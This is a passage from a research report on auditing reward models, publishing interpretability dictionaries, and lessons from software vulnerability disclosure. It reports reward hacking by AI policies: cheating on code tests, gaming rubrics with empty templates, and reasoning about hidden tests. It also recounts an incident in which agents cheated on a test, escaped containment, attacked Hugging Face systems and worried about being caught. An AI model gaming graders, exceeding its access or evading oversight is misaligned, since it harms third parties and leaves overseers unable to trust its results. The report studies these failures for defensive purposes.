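Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers achieved 64% to 85% of the Auditor's reduction, without anyone reading activations while the policy trained. But in the sycophancy experiment, it left the policy less helpful than the Auditor did, with a helpfulness score of 70.4 compared with 78.6. The Hacker had practised against the Auditor, so access to internals may have contributed to the retraining result too.

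The researchers also tested whether activations reveal exploits that are hard to see in the text. They collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model scored highly (0.91 and 0.89 on average). GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave the genuine answers an average of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. However, the Auditor had trained on the Hacker's exploits and GPT-4 hadn't, so a text classifier trained on the same exploits would have been a fairer comparison.

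An Auditor trained only on sycophancy also reduced long-windedness, and one trained only on long-windedness also reduced sycophancy, but neither worked nearly as well against cheating on code tests. Even with the Auditor trained for those tests, the policy cheated almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. Exploiters could also use a public copy of the Auditor to practise avoiding detection, as the Hacker did.

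### The audits compared by access

The table separates the access that each team used to find flaws from the access it used to repair them.

| Audit | Carried out at | Access used to find flaws | Access used for repair | Result of the repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Oxford | Scores, plus gradients for longer answers | No repair | None | All the biases they found |
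| Movva and colleagues | UC Berkeley, Meta | Preference data | Preference data | Safety result up 37% | Flaws that don't appear in the data |
| He and colleagues | Five universities and institutes in China and the US | Scores | Weights | Up 1.0 to 8.5 points on RewardHackBench | Errors on over a fifth of the pairs |
| Bukharin and colleagues | NVIDIA, Georgia Tech | Scores from two reward models | Training data and weights | Two to three times as many useful training steps | Flaws in the three large models, and errors shared by both reward models |
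| Fein and colleagues | Stanford | Scores | Activations | Less bias from length, doubt and position | Sycophancy and preferences for particular styles |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | ETH Zürich | Scores, plus gradients for rewording | Activations and an SAE | 81% to 100% of reversals from added sentences restored | Most reversals from rewording safety answers, on three of four models |
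| Beigi and colleagues | UC Davis, Virginia Tech, Meta | Scores and activations | Activations during training | Sycophancy cut from 68% to 36% in one policy | Cheating in 18% of code tests, for the same policy |

The table supports Casper and colleagues' argument more strongly for repair than for discovery. Every team that repaired an existing reward model used its weights or activations, and Fein and colleagues' edit worked better than a correction from outside the model. But teams found most of the flaws through scores or data. Reward models are easier to audit this way than chatbots, because auditors can compare the scores directly, whereas somebody has to judge each of a chatbot's answers.

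This comparison leaves open whether internals are useful for discovering flaws. Teams that start with scores will find the flaws that scores reveal, and none of the seven measured how many more they would have found by searching the same model's internals. None of them used internals to show that a flaw was absent, the task for which Casper and colleagues expect queries to be weakest.

Movva and colleagues' work exposed a serious flaw and led to a large repair without access to a reward model's internals, which also supports their recommendation to give auditors training data. mathbabe wouldn't see the importance of weights for repairs as an objection to score-only audits, since mathbabe doesn't consider repair an auditor's job. But an audit doesn't make a policy safer unless someone acts on it, and six of these seven teams did both the audit and the repair.

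### Open weights, public dictionaries and freedom to publish

Arguments for open auditing often group together downloading the weights, using a public feature dictionary, and publishing audit findings, but a developer could allow any of these without the others.

Open weights contributed the most to these audits, by letting researchers compute as many scores as their hardware allowed and test repairs without asking permission. Skywork's reward models appear in five of the seven studies, and none of those five teams worked for Skywork. A developer could provide the same access through a secure service, but would then have to approve each team. University researchers with an unusual idea, such as scoring an entire vocabulary, might not have been approved. Unlimited scoring is also the main advantage attackers gain from open weights.

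There is much less evidence for the value of public dictionaries. None of these audits depended on a dictionary that someone else had published for the reward model under study. The ETH Zürich team trained its own SAEs, and Movva and colleagues built theirs from preference data. SARM's editable weights make some repairs easier, but they come as part of the reward model. These studies can't show how much time a published dictionary would have saved.

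What an auditor can publish depends on the terms of the audit as well as on access. An outsider who sees only a model's scores may be free to publish everything, even when a contractor who sees all of its weights has to keep every finding confidential. Publishing lets developers who weren't involved in the audit use its findings. For example, anyone who trains on LMArena data can act on Movva and colleagues' finding about refusals, even if their own reward model is private. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because a report of "no serious flaws" means little if readers don't know whether the auditor could look for them.

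Publishing a flaw can also prompt developers to overcorrect it, as the newer models' penalty for long answers suggests. Fein and colleagues detected that overcorrection because they could test the repaired models themselves. If the developers had published only a statement that they had removed length bias, outsiders could not have checked it.

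## Which tools are public and what has been observed since

As of December 2026, anyone can download a strong reward model, but few feature dictionaries exist for reward models. Most public dictionaries are for ordinary language models.

### Tools for reward models

Skywork, a Chinese AI company, has released reward models in several sizes, including the 8B model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. NVIDIA has released Nemotron reward models with 70 and 340 billion parameters. Older open models include Starling 7B, from researchers at UC Berkeley, and RM-Mistral-7B. The weights of all these models are public, but the largest Nemotron model is hard for most people to run because its weights take up about 680 gigabytes at the usual precision.

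SARM is the closest thing to a complete public dictionary for a reward model. An outsider could rebuild it from the code Zhang and colleagues published, the Llama 3 models they started from, the public web text they used to train the SAE, and a public Skywork dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. Skywork used the same pairs for an earlier generation of its own reward models, so SARM's features may indicate what those models reward. They could also be misleading, because reward models from a single developer can differ sharply.

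The other dictionaries are SAEs from individual research projects. Riggs and Brinkmann's cover a weak reward model from several years ago. The SAFER team's cover small safety models that the team trained itself, and the team openly warned of misuse. The ETH Zürich researchers, however, trained SAEs for current Skywork models as part of their work on unstable preferences.

### Dictionaries for ordinary language models

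Much larger dictionaries exist for the language models that developers turn into reward models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main collections and adds a new one.

| Collection | Released by | Language models covered | Text used to train the SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemma 2 | Private |
| Llama Scope | A team led from Fudan University, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Public |
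| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Gemma 3 | Private |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models | Public |

Three of the five collections rely on private text, so outsiders couldn't reproduce them exactly.

None of the collections lists what a reward model rewards, but someone could use them to find out. For example, Skywork built one of its reward models from Qwen3-1.7B, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes SAEs for all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with about 900,000 features in total for each of two settings. A person could pass the reward model's activations through these SAEs and estimate each feature's effect on the score, as Riggs and Brinkmann did with their own SAEs.

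It is less clear whether this would work well. Fine-tuning a language model into a reward model changes its activations, so the SAE features may no longer fit. A forum post co-written by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, suggests they might, but reward models are trained differently from chat models. Public SAEs also miss part of what a model represents, and that part could include a reward model's flaw. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs from several of these collections. On one layer of a small Gemma 2 model, two Gemma Scope SAEs left 19% and 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

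Auditors who download a sparse autoencoder also have to trust that no one has planted a hidden flaw in it, a risk discussed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

The Qwen team acknowledges that interpretability research doesn't yet have sufficient safeguards. It forbids using Qwen-Scope to interfere with a model's abilities for non-scientific purposes or to produce harmful content, and anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use it. The rules give the team grounds for legal action, but they don't stop a copy that someone has already downloaded from working.

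The team also used its SAEs in a way that could affect reward hacking. Language models occasionally get stuck repeating themselves, but this happens so rarely during reinforcement learning that training does little to discourage it. The researchers found features that cause repetition and amplified them in one answer per group, so the policy regularly received low rewards for repeating itself. Repetition then fell much faster than in ordinary training for all three models they tried.

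The same technique could backfire if the grader overrates the amplified behaviour, because training would then reinforce a hack that the policy might never have tried. This would require a dictionary for the policy, and those are far more common than dictionaries for reward models. But only a developer could do it, probably by accident. The Qwen team first planned to amplify features that would produce better answers, but this didn't work well because amplification alone couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked making the text less fluent.

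### What the leading labs release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the reward models behind their main products private. Anthropic does publish interpretability tools, but for other developers' open models.

One of these tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The team released its training code and finished versions for popular open models. It couldn't easily release a finished version for Claude, because each one contains two retrained copies of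 the model it explains, so publishing it would come close to publishing Claude's weights.

In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe another tool, which estimates the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They released the code and an online demonstration on an open Qwen model, so people can try the tool without running the model themselves.

Anthropic also uses interpretability tools internally. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic now monitors its models in production using tools that translate activations into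 text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

These tools examine the model that produces the answers, not the reward model that scored those answers in training. They could reveal that Claude is trying to please a grader, but the published versions wouldn't show an outsider what Anthropic's reward models overrate.

### Learning a judge's tastes from scores alone

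Researchers have used reward gradients to attack open reward models, but in the experiments described so far they worked on their own copies, not on systems that other people relied on. The hacks that developers and evaluators documented in 2025 and 2026 mostly involve tests, rubrics and language model judges, and many required only repeated attempts.

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "uses clear language" or "mentions the main side effects". A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the policy's reward is

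$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the last asks for good organisation. An answer with tidy headings and no useful content earns 0.2. If most rubrics include a criterion like this, the policy can collect the same reward on almost every prompt.

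In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions in this way. The judge was GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public, so the policy couldn't have benefited from a published dictionary or gradient. Qwen3's original training also couldn't have included the rubrics, because the model came out before the rubric dataset did. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on a separate set of questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

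Both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8B policy peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The table shows average scores for the 8B policy between steps 400 and 600, and the earlier peak.

| Subject | GPT-4o mini, late average | Stronger judge, peak | Stronger judge, late average | Stronger judge, late average with about half the criteria dropped |
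|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 68.5% | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 87.6% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The stronger judge can make mistakes too, and the researchers ran each setting only once. But its scores rose and then fell, whereas a judge that was simply stricter would have given lower scores throughout. The answers also got worse. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question ran up to the length limit.

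The last column shows the effect of the researchers' remedy, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. A template that satisfies one criterion then earns no reward for it on the steps that omit that criterion. The remedy helped most on criteria that require substance. For example, the stronger judge accepted 55.9% of the comparisons that science rubrics require, compared with 41.9% without the remedy. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the policy's current answers, did slightly worse on the medical questions than no remedy.

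A published account of GPT-4o mini's preferences might have led the policy to start hacking before step 240. But such an account was hardly necessary, since the policy found an effective template without one in a fairly short training run.

### Hacks in frontier models

Reward hacking is also common in much larger models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. Goodfire's broad definition covers cases where a model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem itself.

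Copying a remembered solution depends on the solution having been published, not on a public tool for examining the grader. These rates also limit how much a tool could increase hacking. If a model already hacks in half of its attempts, the rate can at most double.

Access to the models' internals helped the defenders in this case. Goodfire's researchers compared activations on simple examples of code to find a direction associated with cheating. Detectors based on this direction caught hacks that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. The researchers needed the models' weights for this, but they did not need a published dictionary.

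An incident at OpenAI is more relevant to the worry about publication. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat on the test as a main cause. After gaining internet access, some agents read the test's published paper and code.

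According to OpenAI, the public code makes it easy to work out the correct answers, and most of the agents had already got theirs by cheating. The paper also described a second check, on whether an agent had found the answer by the intended method. Many agents worried about failing this check, and in many cases they were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer. OpenAI's internal version of the grader didn't include the check, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

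Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took part in an independent investigation. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for surveillance footage that could expose them. She was surprised by how detailed the agents' reasoning about the scorer was.

A public dictionary for one reward model could similarly mislead an agent trained with a different one, and the agent might pursue features that its actual grader doesn't reward. That would limit how much the dictionary helps with reward hacking, but the incident shows that a failed attempt to satisfy a grader can still do serious harm. It also suggests that capable agents will search for information about graders on their own. Still, OpenAI describes most reward hacks as simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public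 websites.

### What a lack of reports would show

None of these hacks required a feature dictionary or a reward gradient, but this is only weak evidence that publishing such tools is safe. People have had little opportunity to misuse dictionaries for reward models because few exist. The most valuable targets are the private reward models of leading developers, and outsiders can rarely submit text to them directly.

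An exploit's origin would also be hard to establish. An answer that ends with an unnecessary offer of help looks the same whether its author found the trick in a dictionary, guessed it or copied it from someone else. If the exploit came from a policy, an investigator would have to work out whether a few documents among trillions of training tokens had influenced the policy's behaviour.

The investigators of the OpenAI incident had unusually good evidence, including more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material. One of those agents had taken part in the hack. The investigators don't think it deceived them, but Axios reports that they have no way to confirm this. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May,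 weeks before the company understood its significance.

Suppose five people had used a public tool to exploit reward models in working systems, and each case had a 10% chance that someone would notice it, trace it to the tool and report it. There would be a 59% chance of no reports. With 50 such cases, that chance would fall to about 0.5%. At that reporting rate, a lack of reports would be good evidence against widespread misuse, but not against a handful of cases. If each case had only a 1% chance of being reported, there would be a 61% chance of no reports even with 50 cases.

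The record also over-represents hacks that are easy to prove, such as an agent altering a test or copying an answer. When a policy becomes slightly more flattering because its reward model overrates flattery, there is no such evidence, and users may even like the result.

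## What computer security suggests about publishing reward model flaws

Few people have had a chance to misuse a reward model dictionary, so there is little direct evidence of what happens after someone publishes one. Computer security researchers, by contrast, have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws, and they have measured how publication affects repairs and attacks.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

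In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Keeping the design secret is a poor defence because designs leak, and replacing one takes much longer than choosing a new key.

This is advice about how to build a system. It doesn't require anyone to publish a design or imply that publishing a known flaw is harmless. Publishing a sound cipher's design doesn't make it less secure, but a flawed cipher may have been safe only because nobody had examined it.

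Reward models fall well short of Kerckhoffs's standard. They have no key, so a developer who learns that exploiters know about a flaw has to change the model itself. In the experiments described so far, the closest thing to a key is Yang and colleagues' practice of leaving out random criteria at each training step, because the policy can't predict which criteria will count next. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, developers should aim for graders that stay reliable when everyone knows how they work. Until developers have such graders, keeping a particular flaw secret can still give them time to repair it.

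### Three ways to handle a flaw

A researcher who finds a software flaw can immediately publish all the details, which is called full disclosure. This warns users and pressures the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software), but it also informs attackers before a fix exists. Under non-disclosure, the flaw stays secret, perhaps because the finder has sold it to an intelligence agency that plans to use it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

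The deadline exists because vendors can be slow to fix flaws. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. For over a decade before the team was set up, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to publish. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Silvanovich (2026) announced this rule in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November, along with a plan to shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days. The team's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions, but it has made only five in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that were made public 216 days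 after they were reported.

Until November, the team usually waited 30 days after a fix before publishing the flaw, so that users had time to install the fix. Silvanovich explains that this delay no longer protects anyone, because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. AI has also helped the team find several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and the team has less time to negotiate over each one.

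Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces a 90-day disclosure deadline with 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting in January 2027. The company argues that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. It reports that people are rediscovering flaws more often but gives no figure. Silvanovich opposes basing deadlines on severity, arguing that attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a minor one.

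### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than less severe ones, and open source projects patched faster than closed source vendors. These results are 20 years old, and vendors have since changed how they handle reports.

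Project Zero's more recent figures are consistent with a benefit from deadlines, although they lack a control group. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 85% of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 12% within a two-week grace period. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates.

Vendors will have to work much faster to meet the new deadlines. By early November, they had fixed 57 of the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2026, according to the team's *Reporting Transparency* page. Half of the fixes took 42 days or less, but only 19 took 30 days or less. Six other flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix. Five of those were in Google's Android and Pixel products, so even a company that sponsors a strict disclosure policy can miss its deadlines.

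### What attackers do after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș used records from 11 million computers to measure attacks before and after flaws were disclosed. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

This evidence supports both sides of the disclosure debate. Secrecy hadn't protected the victims of the early attacks, but disclosure let many more attackers join in. Attacks increased so much partly because the early ones were rare and carefully targeted. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers had already found, so it can't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that no attacker knows about.

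Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws has little short-term effect on attackers. Attackers usually need to combine several flaws to break into a modern device, and a report normally describes only one. An attacker skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found a different flaw. But Project Zero also says that some attackers wait for flaws that take little extra work to exploit, such as errors in a program's logic.

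Most reward model flaws resemble those easy cases. If a reward model overrates polite closings, anyone can exploit the flaw just by adding one to a response. Project Zero's argument that attackers have plenty of other flaws to choose from may still apply, but its argument about the work needed to exploit a flaw doesn't.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely someone else is to find it. Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of that likelihood. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that had been secret. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year, and that an exploit and its flaw last 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records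 of more than 4,300 reported flaws and estimated that between 15% and 20% are found independently at least twice within a year.

The samples probably account for much of the difference. RAND's exploits came from people who wanted to keep them and had reason to choose flaws that others would miss. The flaws in the other study came from public records of software that many people were searching. Both studies also predate the AI systems that now find flaws.

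*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a paper by Arora, Telang and Xu, analyses how long vendors should have before disclosure. The paper takes into account that the deadline affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. A simpler calculation shows why the rediscovery rate matters. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it after $F$ days, and attackers find it independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per day. The expected number of days on which an attacker knows about the unfixed flaw is

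$$E = F - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda F}}{\lambda} \;\approx\; \frac{\lambda F^2}{2},$$

where the approximation holds when rediscovery is unlikely before the fix. The table gives the result for three rates. The first is RAND's estimate, the second is the top of the range that Herr and colleagues found, and the third is an invented figure for a world where AI makes rediscovery common.

| Chance of rediscovery within a year | Fixed after 180 days | Fixed after 90 days | Fixed after 30 days |
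|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 2.6 days | 0.6 days | 0.1 days |
| 20% | 9.6 days | 2.4 days | 0.3 days |
| 80% | 56 days | 16 days | 1.9 days |

Under full disclosure, attackers know about the flaw throughout the repair. Even if publication shortened a 180-day repair by 29 days, as in Arora and colleagues' results, users would be exposed for 151 days. Private reporting exposes them for less time at all three rates, provided the vendor acts. With private reporting, halving the repair time cuts exposure to about a quarter, which is a strong argument for deadlines. The calculation overstates the danger of waiting because it assumes that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is hostile.

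No one seems to have measured a rediscovery rate for reward models, but it is probably high for common flaws. Several teams discussed in earlier sections independently found a preference for padding or a penalty for expressing doubt, so keeping those flaws secret would protect nobody. Christian and colleagues found that one model gave an extremely low score to "homosexuals". That flaw is less likely to be rediscovered, because most people would never have thought to test for it.

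### Exploitation now that AI finds flaws

Recent figures show that attackers often exploit a flaw within days of its publication, or even before it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a flaw, measured from the release of its patch. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) draws on attacks against the servers of CrowdSec's customers and users. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7, and Rapid7's own *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) covers the previous year. The security company VulnCheck published two analyses by Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026).

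| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024, −7 days in 2025 | Help Net Security |
| Exploited flaws attacked within a week of publication, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 63%, including 36% within a day | CrowdSec |
| Exploitation that began within a week of disclosure, third quarter of 2026 | 71% | Pogorelec |
| Median time from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws | Fell from 8.5 to 5 days in 2025 | Rapid7 |
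| Exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication | 24% in 2024, 29% in 2025 | Garrity |
| The same measure, first half of 2026 | 23% | Garrity |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 | Garrity |

The negative averages mean that attackers typically exploited a flaw before a patch was available. Garrity's median is much longer than the other figures, probably because it includes old flaws that attackers had ignored for months or years.

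It isn't clear how much of this speed comes from AI. The average time to exploitation had already fallen below zero in 2024. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Google's breach investigations, Kutscher (2026) doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, which is close to the rate for all flaws. The number of published flaws rose by 45% in six months, while the number exploited rose by 10%.

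The evidence from later in 2026 points more strongly to AI. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). They attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in attacks on previously unknown ones. Attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and published reports than to search for new flaws. In one case, an AI agent built by a security company found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week.

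Even a vague warning about a flaw can now be enough for someone to exploit it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw when he knew only roughly what it involved. Someone who hears that a reward model "has a problem with the ends of answers" could likewise have an agent write a few hundred endings and score them all with the model. Publishers therefore can't rely on leaving out the details to prevent exploitation if exploiters have unlimited access to the scores.

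Meanwhile, defenders are still slow to patch flaws. The median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days, according to Moody's figures reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

### What a patch means for a reward model

A software patch replaces faulty code, and users who install it are normally safe from that flaw. Patches can be incomplete or introduce new flaws, but developers can usually test whether a particular attack still works. Repairing a reward model usually means retraining it, which may reduce a flaw without removing it. Someone has to decide how large a preference for long answers is acceptable, and developers can overcorrect, as the newer models' penalty for length shows.

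A fixed publication date may therefore suit reward models even better than software. Silvanovich writes that agreeing with a vendor on whether a flaw is fixed often takes several exchanges, which is one reason the new policy no longer depends on whether it is. An auditor and a developer could argue for much longer about whether a bias in a reward model has been fixed.

Deadlines can also distort a developer's priorities. Some vendors told Project Zero that an overly aggressive deadline would lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or to stop trying if they couldn't meet it. A reward model developer facing a short deadline might add training data until the reported bias no longer shows up on one benchmark, without checking whether the model now has the opposite bias.

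Some repairs are quick. A developer could distribute Fein and colleagues' length edit, for example, within a day. It resembles the emergency measures that some software vendors use, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. But for an open reward model, releasing this repair also reveals the flaw. If $w$ is the list of old weights and $w'$ the list of new ones, subtracting one from the other gives

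$$w' - w = -\alpha\,(w^{\top}p)\,p,$$

which is a multiple of $p$, the direction that represents length. An exploiter could run a collection of texts through the model and see which ones lie furthest along that direction. A retrained model wouldn't reveal the flaw so neatly, but the exploiter could score the same texts with both versions and read the ones whose scores had fallen most. Project Zero similarly treats a public source code patch as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw.

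Policies already trained on the faulty scores need their own repair. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, points out that when one company supplies a component to another, a flaw isn't fixed for users until they install an update containing the repaired component. Reward models add another step, because the developer has to retrain the policy with the repaired reward model, or correct the policy's behavior some other way, before replacing the version people are using.

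Despite this delay, researchers needn't keep the flaw secret until every policy has been replaced. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will keep padding them whether or not anyone publishes a report, and the report could help users recognise the problem. Publication poses the most risk to people who still use the old reward model to rank or filter text from outsiders, and they may only need to install the new version.

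### Shared flaws and missing owners

Reward models often inherit flaws from public data. If a public set of preference pairs introduces a bias, as Skywork's might, anyone who reads about that bias in one model has reason to suspect it in every other model trained on the same pairs.

Software also suffers from flaws in shared components, but the components are easier to trace and the fixes are easier to copy. If a widely used image library has a flaw, its maintainers can release corrected code for every program that uses it. A corrected reward model is of little use to a developer whose own model has a different design. Corrected preference data would be more useful, as Movva and colleagues' repair of the LMArena data suggests, but each developer would still have to retrain their model.

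It may also be unclear whom to notify. Different groups may have collected the preferences, built the base language model and trained the reward model, and the people who use the reward model to train policies may never have told anyone they do. Project Zero normally reports a flaw only to the vendor or project that has to fix it, and declines to share reports with other affected organisations. It has found that wider sharing before publication leads to leaks and slower patches. For a flaw in shared preference data, telling only the data's publisher would leave most affected developers uninformed until the disclosure deadline.

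Shayne Longpre and colleagues addressed this problem for AI systems in general in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. The shared system is the most relevant to reward models, because a coordinator could keep a confidential list of which developers use which preference datasets and warn every developer using a dataset found to teach a bias. Developers might refuse to join, since the list would reveal how they train their models. The system would also have to accept reports of biases, which many existing security programmes aren't designed to handle.

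### When publication favours defenders

In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe conclude that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, how easily they can use it, and whether defenders can find a solution and get people to adopt it.

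These conditions favour publishing common flaws such as length bias. Exploiters already know about them, and policies find them by chance. Developers have several partial repairs to choose from, and a public report prompts more of them to look for the flaw. The case for publishing an obscure flaw in a widely copied reward model is much weaker. Exploiters would probably have missed the flaw and can use it as soon as it is published, while the repair reaches only the developers who hear about it and retrain.

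Repairing a flaw makes a reward model noticeably harder to exploit if it has only a few serious flaws, but hardly helps if it has thousands. With thousands, two people searching separately will also seldom find the same one. At least 90% of Tamber and colleagues' language-model attacks on open reward models still succeeded after hardening, which suggests that there are a great many ways to raise a bad answer's score by odd substitutions of words. Broad biases that a policy could easily learn seem to be far fewer, and different teams keep finding the same ones. Publishing and repairing those biases is therefore likely to do more good than publishing individual strings of text that fool one model.

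Security researchers have another reason to publish. Project Zero uses details of individual flaws to look for improvements that prevent whole classes of them. Reward model developers did something similar when they responded to length bias by changing how they select training data.

### The debate over publishing interpretability research

AI safety researchers have been arguing since at least 2023 about whether to publish interpretability work. The main worry has been that a better understanding of neural networks will help people build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe, rather than that it will make reward hacking easier.

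In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability research but asks researchers to keep private any insight that could significantly advance AI capabilities. He would like them to share such insights freely within a network of people from different organisations who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepts that secrecy would slow the research. He guesses that the field is not yet close to such insights and still needs to grow, but that it will have to become more private before it succeeds. He considers it much more important to stop people from publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

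Those who favour publication reply that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so attracting more people to it helps safety a lot. They also point out that interpretability has produced very few advances in capabilities. This may not last, since a tool that explains a model well enough to make it safe could also show how to improve it. Some researchers would decide case by case, showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Hobbhahn, who argues that interpretability gives defenders an advantage, also accepts some selective sharing.

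One commenter on Soares's essay thinks people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is more like developing software, the tools will improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could easily look inside their models. Another commenter worries that the more cautious researchers will be the ones who agree to hold back, leaving the fastest progress to people who think safety will take care of itself.

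The objection about capabilities is weak for a dictionary of one reward model. A list of the properties that the model overrates would hardly help anyone build a more powerful AI system, except by helping them train a better reward model. The argument that tools improve through use does apply, since a user who noticed a misleading label in a public dictionary could correct it for everyone. But the debate offers little guidance on reward hacking, because someone can exploit a flaw without a better understanding of neural networks.

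### Four ways to release a dictionary

Someone who has built a dictionary for a reward model, with labels and measured effects, has at least four options.

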